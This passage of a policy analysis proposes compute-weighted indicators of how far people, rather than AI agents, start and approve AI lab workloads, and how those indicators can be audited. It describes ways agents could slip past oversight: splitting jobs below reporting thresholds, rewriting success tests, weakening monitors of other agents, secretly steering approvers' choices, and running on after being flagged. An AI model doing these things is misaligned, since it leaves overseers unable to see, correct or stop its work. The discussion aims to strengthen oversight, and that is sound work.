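| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | training, or plans to train, a very large model | a user and a workload |
| EU AI Act | a model whose training passes 10²⁵ operations | a workload |
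| SB 53 | how it manages the risks of internal use | a user's process for making decisions |
| RAISE Act | safety practices and incidents | a user's conduct |

The thresholds also leave out most research. The agent's experiment at Abilene would perform at most 5,120 × 3,600 × (2 × 10¹⁵), or about 3.7 × 10²², operations. About 2,700 such experiments would reach 10²⁶, and they would count together only if they trained the same model. High thresholds are reasonable because reporting every small experiment would overwhelm regulators with paperwork. But an AI agent could direct a great deal of compute through separate experiments that each stay far below the limit.

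### Renting chips that a company can't buy

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company can rent the same kind of chip in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought the chips, which provided about 5,800 H100e if they were GB200s. A government that tracked only hardware could have confirmed the location and owner of every chip without learning about INF Tech.

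The law behind the controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the US government regulate sensitive items when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It doesn't explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). But in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for certain military or weapons purposes. Providers often don't know what the training is for.

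The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to a foreign person who accesses an item under US jurisdiction over a network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. As of June 2026, the Senate had not passed either version.

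If it became law, officials would have to track customers as well as shipments. Customers are harder to track because a chip may cross a border once but serve hundreds of them in a year, some through resellers or shell companies. Providers would have more reason to check who was renting their machines, but they would not necessarily learn more about the jobs those customers ran.

The same gap would matter for an international agreement to stop dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build the ability to halt such work worldwide, and see control over specialised chips as one way to do it. Their open research questions include how governments could monitor compute they already know about.

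## Indicators based on who starts and who approves large workloads

An AI company can obey the reporting laws in Europe, California and New York without revealing how much of its computing was chosen by people rather than AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast how far AI is automating AI research, and recommended collecting indicators more systematically. Several groups have since proposed indicators. Most of them want to track automation or verify a slowdown, but the same data could help show who decides how computing power is used.

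### What companies could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee it. Three of them relate to decisions about compute.

Metric 7 is a survey about AI's role in major decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. For each decision, researchers would record what AI did, for example whether it proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the form managers already sign before a training run.

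The survey could reveal influence that a job log misses. If an AI agent drafts three training runs and an executive picks one, the log may list only the executive. But the answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, and each company would have to choose which decisions count as major.

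Metric 12 measures how a company divides its compute among evaluation, experiments, internal inference, serving customers and the different stages of training. If internal inference grows much faster than customer use, AI agents are probably doing more of the research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may simply have become bigger. More efficient software or a change in customer demand can also shift these shares, and companies may define the categories differently. A more basic limit for a study of influence is that the metric doesn't record who chose how to use the compute.

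Metric 14 is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. It might state that agents can change test code freely but need a person's signature to start a training run. Written permissions may not match practice, since managers can easily grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. The actions also have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare across companies. A list that permits a lot isn't necessarily dangerous, because an AI system could be more reliable than the people it replaces.

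A permission list can show that a standing budget exists without showing its size. To fill that gap, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes measuring how much compute agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. It also proposes that each company list the decisions it reserves for people and report any case in which an agent made one anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

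The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that companies publish the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. This ratio comes closest to measuring who starts workloads, weighted by the compute each workload uses. It doesn't measure approval, since a person may have refused or rewritten any number of AI-designed experiments.

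### A database that links jobs to agents

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a database that could supply most of the missing detail. Each company would record every workload and the GPU-hours it used. The entry for a research job would also list its owner, the chip type, the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any other jobs or agents the job started. The company would separately log each agent's own running time, along with the model, any transcript the company keeps, and a pointer to each research job the agent launched.

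An auditor investigating the imaginary 512-chip experiment at Abilene could follow these pointers from the job's entry to the agent that submitted it, and from the agent's entry to a transcript containing the researcher's original request. If a second agent had started the first one, the pointers would also identify that agent. Slurm's standard records would trace the job only to a login, which might belong to a shared service account.

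Dean and Larsen intend the database to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its development of more capable AI, not to measure influence. The company would use both AI and human reviewers to sort its workloads into categories such as research that improves AI capabilities, other research, and customer service. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to appear in the sample. An outside auditor would check the result.

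In an example from Larsen and Dean (2026), a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and then uses more than half of its compute to serve customers. In a blog summary of the proposal, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion of progress by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

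A company could stay within such a cap while agents chose every experiment, or exceed it with a training run that its chief executive designed and approved. The slowdown and human involvement in decisions therefore need separate measurements, even if both come from the same database.

The proposed entries also don't include an approver. To measure approval, a company would have to record who authorised the job, when they did so, what they changed and whether a standing budget covered it. It would also have to keep a record of proposals that people refused, since these never become jobs and so don't appear in a workload log.

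Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue for this kind of record on wider grounds. They want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, and the company to write the record before anyone acts on the decision. An objection added afterwards shows only that somebody objected, not that the objection could have changed anything.

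### Five indicators weighted by compute

With those additions, a company could calculate five indicators. They count H100-hours, the work that one H100-equivalent can do in an hour, so a run that uses a million H100-hours counts a thousand times as much as one that uses a thousand.

- The human-initiated share is the fraction of hours used by jobs that a person proposed.
- The specifically approved share is the fraction used by jobs that a person authorised individually and could have refused. Jobs that run under a standing budget don't count.
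- The share originated or altered by people is the fraction used by jobs that a person either proposed or changed in substance before they ran.
- The refusal rate is the hours requested in proposals that approvers rejected, divided by the hours requested in all proposals they decided on.
- The effective number of approvers measures how widely people share the power to approve.

The last indicator has a short formula:

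N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one person's share of the specifically approved hours. Ten people who each approve a tenth of the hours give N = 10, and one person who approves everything gives N = 1. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

These indicators apply Dahl's method of counting successful proposals and vetoes, but adjust for workload size because AI workloads vary in size far more than a city council's decisions do.

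### A register of 1,000 jobs

Suppose people own all of a company's chips, directly or through shares. In one month the chips do 100 million H100-hours of work, about as much as 139,000 H100s running nonstop. The company's register lists 1,000 jobs.

| Number of jobs | Who proposed them | Total H100-hours | Average per job | What people did before they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a person | 50 million | 50 million | approved it unchanged |
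| 20 | AI agents | 20 million | 1 million | approved them after changes |
| 79 | AI agents | 20 million | 253,000 | approved them unchanged |
| 900 | AI agents | 10 million | 11,000 | granted a standing budget |

The largest job is a training run that uses about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s running for 60 days. The smallest jobs are on average about twice the size of the experiment at Abilene.

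People initiated 50 million of the 100 million hours, or 50%. They specifically approved 50 + 20 + 20 = 90 million, or 90%. They originated or altered 50 + 20 = 70 million, or 70%. The table below compares these results with a count of jobs and with a register that omits jobs below one million hours, assuming that the jobs in each row of the register are the same size.

| Indicator | By H100-hours | By number of jobs | By H100-hours, large jobs only |
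|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initiated by people | 50% | 0.1% | 71% |
| Specifically approved by people | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Originated or altered by people | 70% | 2.1% | 100% |

All of these percentages describe the same month. An executive could truthfully reassure the public that people approved 100% of large workloads, and a critic could truthfully reply that AI agents initiated 99.9% of jobs. Readers can't interpret either figure well without knowing what was counted.

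Weighting by hours is the best starting point for measuring who directs the chips, but one very large run can dominate the result. If the company had finished its training run a month earlier, the human-initiated share of the remaining 50 million hours would be zero and the specifically approved share would be 80%, even though nobody's authority had changed. The indicators should therefore cover several months, or be reported separately for large training runs and other research.

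The threshold makes reporting easier, because the company would report 21 jobs instead of 1,000. But it also leaves out 30 million hours, all of which agents initiated. A company that uses a threshold should state what share of its compute the reported jobs cover, which is 70% in this case.

The register can't provide a refusal rate because it lists only jobs that ran. Suppose the approvers also rejected six proposals totaling 10 million hours and didn't change the size of any other job. The refusal rate would be 10 / (90 + 10) = 10% by hours and 6 / 106, or about 6%, by number of proposals.

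A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more control. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed, more informative than the number of stops. By that standard, the 20 million hours that people altered are better evidence of control than the 10 million they refused. An approver who tells an agent to use different data may have more influence over research than one who occasionally rejects a poor proposal.

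#### How many people approved

Suppose one person approved the 50-million-hour run and another approved the other 99 jobs that needed approval, which used 40 million hours. Their shares of the approved hours are 5/9 and 4/9, so:

N = 1 / ((5/9)² + (4/9)²) = 81/41 ≈ 2

If ten managers divided the second person's 40 million hours equally, the company would have 11 approvers, but N would rise only to about 3 because one person would still control more than half of the approved hours.

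If the company instead required its chief executive to approve all 1,000 jobs, the specifically approved share would rise to 100% but N would fall to 1.

Decisions made by committees are harder to count. If a five-member committee approved the largest run and the company credited a fifth of the hours to each member, N would look much higher, even if the chair always had the final word. Rosenbacke and colleagues would attach each decision to a particular person and separately record who challenged it.

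### Splitting a job in two

A threshold gives teams and agents a reason to keep their jobs small. In the register, the 20 agent-proposed jobs that people changed used exactly one million hours each. If the agents had split each job into two of 500,000 hours, all 40 would have fallen below the threshold, and only the human-proposed training run would have remained. The reported human-initiated share would have risen from 71% to 100%, although agents would have initiated the same amount of work.

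Without a threshold, the split would not change the hour-weighted indicators, as long as people still approved and changed the smaller jobs. If the smaller jobs were instead small enough to run under the standing budget, the specifically approved share would fall from 90% to 70%. That drop would be correct, because 20 million hours would no longer be individually approved.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) is about people who split jobs to avoid regulation. Banks face a similar problem when customers divide a large payment into several small ones to stay below a reporting limit. An AI developer could train a model in a series of short jobs, each continuing from where the last one stopped. It could also divide the training among several cloud accounts, or disguise it as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

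To link the pieces, Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers verify who their customers are, record the size and type of large jobs, and share this information with each other or a regulator. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Under these assumptions, detection only has to slow the developer so much that the finished model is out of date, rather than make evasion impossible.

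Linking jobs should be easier inside one company, because a database like Dean and Larsen's would already record which agent started each one. But deciding which jobs belong together is harder, because an ordinary study can consist of 300 short experiments, none of which needs a half-trained model from the one before.

Suppose all 900 small jobs in the register belonged to three studies. Each study would have used about 3.3 million hours, more than any of the 20 jobs that people changed. If the company counted each study as one workload, all three would exceed the threshold, and the share of large workloads that people specifically approved would fall from 100% to 70/80, or 88%.

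Grouping jobs by study would also address a danger that Pistillo and colleagues see in company-wide averages, which can hide a line of research where AI does every task if people remain involved in most other lines. They recommend that companies flag any line of research that AI leads from beginning to end. In the example, AI could have led one of the three studies this way even though people approved 90% of the company's hours.

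### When nobody knows whose idea it was

To measure the human-initiated share, someone has to decide who proposed each job. This is easy when an agent works alone overnight, but much harder when a researcher and an agent develop an experiment together over a week. Pistillo and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed only the overall direction. A researcher might reasonably say people initiated the project but agents initiated the experiments.

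A company can handle part of this problem with a written rule. For example, the rule could define a job's initiator as whoever first specified what the job would test and roughly how much compute it would use. An agent would then initiate six jobs if it chose six experiments to answer a researcher's broad question, but none if it repeated a test on a researcher's instructions.

When a case remains unclear, the company should report a range. For example, if the largest run in the register came from a long exchange between a person and an agent, the human-initiated share would be between 0% and 50%, and the share originated or altered by people would be between 20% and 70%. Such wide ranges would frustrate readers, but they would be less misleading than a single number.

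The register needs separate fields for who is responsible for a job and who proposed it, because companies may otherwise record only a responsible person. Rosenbacke and colleagues have good reason to want a name on standing instructions, since somebody should have to answer for what agents do under them. But the manager who granted the standing budget in the register didn't propose the 900 experiments. Listing that manager as their initiator would raise the human-initiated share from 50% to 60% without anyone making another decision.

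### When AI writes the list of options

Bachrach and Baratz objected to Dahl that counting decisions misses the power to determine what comes up for decision, and their objection applies here too. Suppose an agent reads 400 research ideas and gives five to a vice president, who chooses one and rewrites half of it. The register would correctly show that a person altered the job, but it would not include the 395 ideas the agent left out.

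Metric 7 would catch some of this, because its survey asks whether AI generated the options. A company could also keep the full list and occasionally ask researchers to pick their own five ideas from all 400 before they see the agent's choice. If the two lists usually shared four ideas, the agent would probably be saving the researchers time. If they shared none, it would have a large influence over the agenda, for better or worse.

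A list of proposals includes only ideas that somebody wrote down. If researchers stop thinking of experiments that agents tend to dismiss, nobody could tell from the list. Setting aside some compute for ideas that people develop without agents could show what the list is missing, but that compute would be put to worse use if the agents' ideas were better.

Weighting by compute also gives too little weight to decisions that use almost no chips but affect what many other chips do. An agent might change a rule in the scheduler, rewrite the test that determines which experiments count as successful, or weaken the monitoring of other agents. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate most research tasks while people still set the direction, and that then automating direction-setting too might barely change the metrics. A register of large workloads therefore needs a separate list of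 such decisions.

At present, that list would probably show people in control. Pistillo and colleagues find from public sources that people still set the higher-level directions and decide whether consequential projects go ahead. They expect companies to begin automating these decisions soon, so a record started now would provide a baseline for later years. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics reveal automation only after it has happened, which is another reason to start early.

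### What a company could keep secret

Companies have reason not to publish a full register, because it would reveal how much compute they have, what they are researching and perhaps when they will release their next model. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of major decisions and the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, and note that many leading developers stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

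The indicators reveal much less than the register does. A company could publish that people initiated 50% of its hours and approved 90% without disclosing that the total was 100 million. Still, if the human-initiated share rose from 10% to 50% in a two-week report, competitors might guess that a large training run had begun. Publishing quarterly figures after a delay would reduce that risk, but outsiders would also learn of problems later.

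Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the full record to an outside supervisor and a summary to the public. The public would learn that a decision was made, who was responsible for it and whether anyone had challenged it. Only the supervisor would see the evidence and the challengers' names, which would protect junior staff who object.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead collect confidential reports and publish industry-wide averages. But an average can hide the company that matters most. If four companies of equal size specifically approved 90% of their hours and a fifth approved 10%, the average would still be 74%. The government could see the difference in the separate reports and act on it, but the public would not know about it.

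IFP thinks the public interest in company-level information outweighs commercial secrecy, except for some details of new breakthroughs. But it recommends voluntary publication and would limit legal requirements mainly to risk management. Voluntary publication may not produce much information, because the companies with the best results have the most to gain from it, and a company that left most of its choices to agents could publish nothing.

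### How a company could improve its numbers without changing anything

If investors or regulators reward a high approval rate, companies will look for easy ways to raise it. The manager of the standing budget could select all 900 small jobs on a screen and click "approve", which would bring the specifically approved share to 100% in a few seconds. To prevent this, the definition could require a separate decision and a written reason for each job, but a company could have an AI system write the reasons.

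The refusal rate is even easier to manipulate. If a team submitted one absurd request for 100 million hours, which any approver would reject, the rate would rise from 10% to 55%. Someone could also raise the altered share by making trivial changes. An auditor would have to read a sample of the changes and check whether they affected what the chips computed. A new dataset or a halved budget would count, but a new job name would not.

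Companies could also move jobs that would make their figures look worse to computers outside the register. If the 10 million hours under the standing budget ran on a cloud service that the register didn't cover, the human-initiated share of the remaining 90 million hours would be 56%, and the specifically approved share would be 100%. Dean and Larsen worry especially about unreported outside compute because it can distort a disclosure even when nobody intends to lie. They suggest that companies explicitly state that they don't use any, through a reporting channel with penalties for false statements.

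*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore divides an audit into two tasks, checking that the visible compute did what the company claims and checking that there is no hidden compute. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has can start on the second task by comparing their capacity with the hours in the register. If the company in the example has access to 150,000 H100e, its capacity for a 30-day month is 108 million hours. The register accounts for 100 million, so the company has to explain the other 8 million. Repairs and spare machines could account for all of it, since Dean and Larsen's example has 7% of compute idle, but the company could also easily hide 900 small jobs by reporting their hours as idle time.

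No audit will be exact. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. In the register, that would be 6 million hours. If all of the error concerned approval, the true share of specifically approved hours could be anywhere from 84% to 96%. That would be accurate enough to detect a shift from 90% to 50%, but not to rank two companies at 88% and 91%.

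### Telling real approval from routine approval

Even an honest register can exaggerate human control because, like the 93% approval rate in Claude Code, it doesn't show how carefully people read what they approved. In the invented register, 20 million hours went to workloads that agents proposed and people approved unchanged. People made a real choice about 90% of the hours if the approvers examined those proposals and agreed with them, but closer to 70% if they approved them out of habit.

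Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the approvers. Someone outside the team would write proposals with known flaws, mix them with real ones and count how many the approvers reject or correct. A flawed proposal might ask for ten times the chips it needs, test a model on its own training data or contain code that switches off monitoring. If the approvers passed a flawed proposal, the company would have to stop it before it reached the scheduler.

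Other fields already use this method. The US Transportation Security Administration puts images of fictitious weapons on airport staff's screens to measure how many they notice. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know, or face sanctions. Apollo Research has run comparable tests on AI programs that monitor agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

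Suppose the approvers catch 15 of 20 flawed proposals, or 75%. With so few tests, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The company should also check how often they reject sound proposals, because if they reject 75% of those too, they aren't distinguishing good from bad. The catch rate measures how well approvers notice a certain kind of flaw, not what share of the approved hours people controlled, so a company should report it next to the approved share rather than multiply the two.

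The test will probably overstate how well approvers catch flaws. People are more careful when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Adding 20 flawed proposals to 100 real ones would also make flaws far more common than usual, and so easier to spot. A company could reduce both effects by spreading the flawed proposals over a year.

Approvers who catch seeded flaws may still defer to an AI agent when several proposals are sound. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly instructed to favour. A company could run a similar check by giving approvers two good proposals and randomly changing which one the agent recommends. If approvers pick proposal A 60% of the time whichever one the agent recommends, they are judging for themselves. If they pick it 90% of the time when the agent recommends it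 and 20% when it doesn't, the recommendation largely determines their choice.

Approvers could also record a preliminary judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. The company could limit the time this takes by reserving it for larger jobs. At half an hour each, the 99 agent-proposed jobs that people approved individually would take about 50 hours a month. Doing the same for all 999 agent-proposed jobs would take about 500 hours, or the full working time of three people. The additional 450 hours would go to jobs that used only 10% of the compute.

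The standing budget needs a different test, because nobody approves its jobs in advance and people's control depends on being able to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the authority to stop something as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A company could hold unannounced drills in which a manager orders a halt and an observer measures how long the jobs keep running. It could also measure the time from when an agent does something wrong to when its jobs stop. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. On 512 chips, that last delay would use 1,280 chip-hours.
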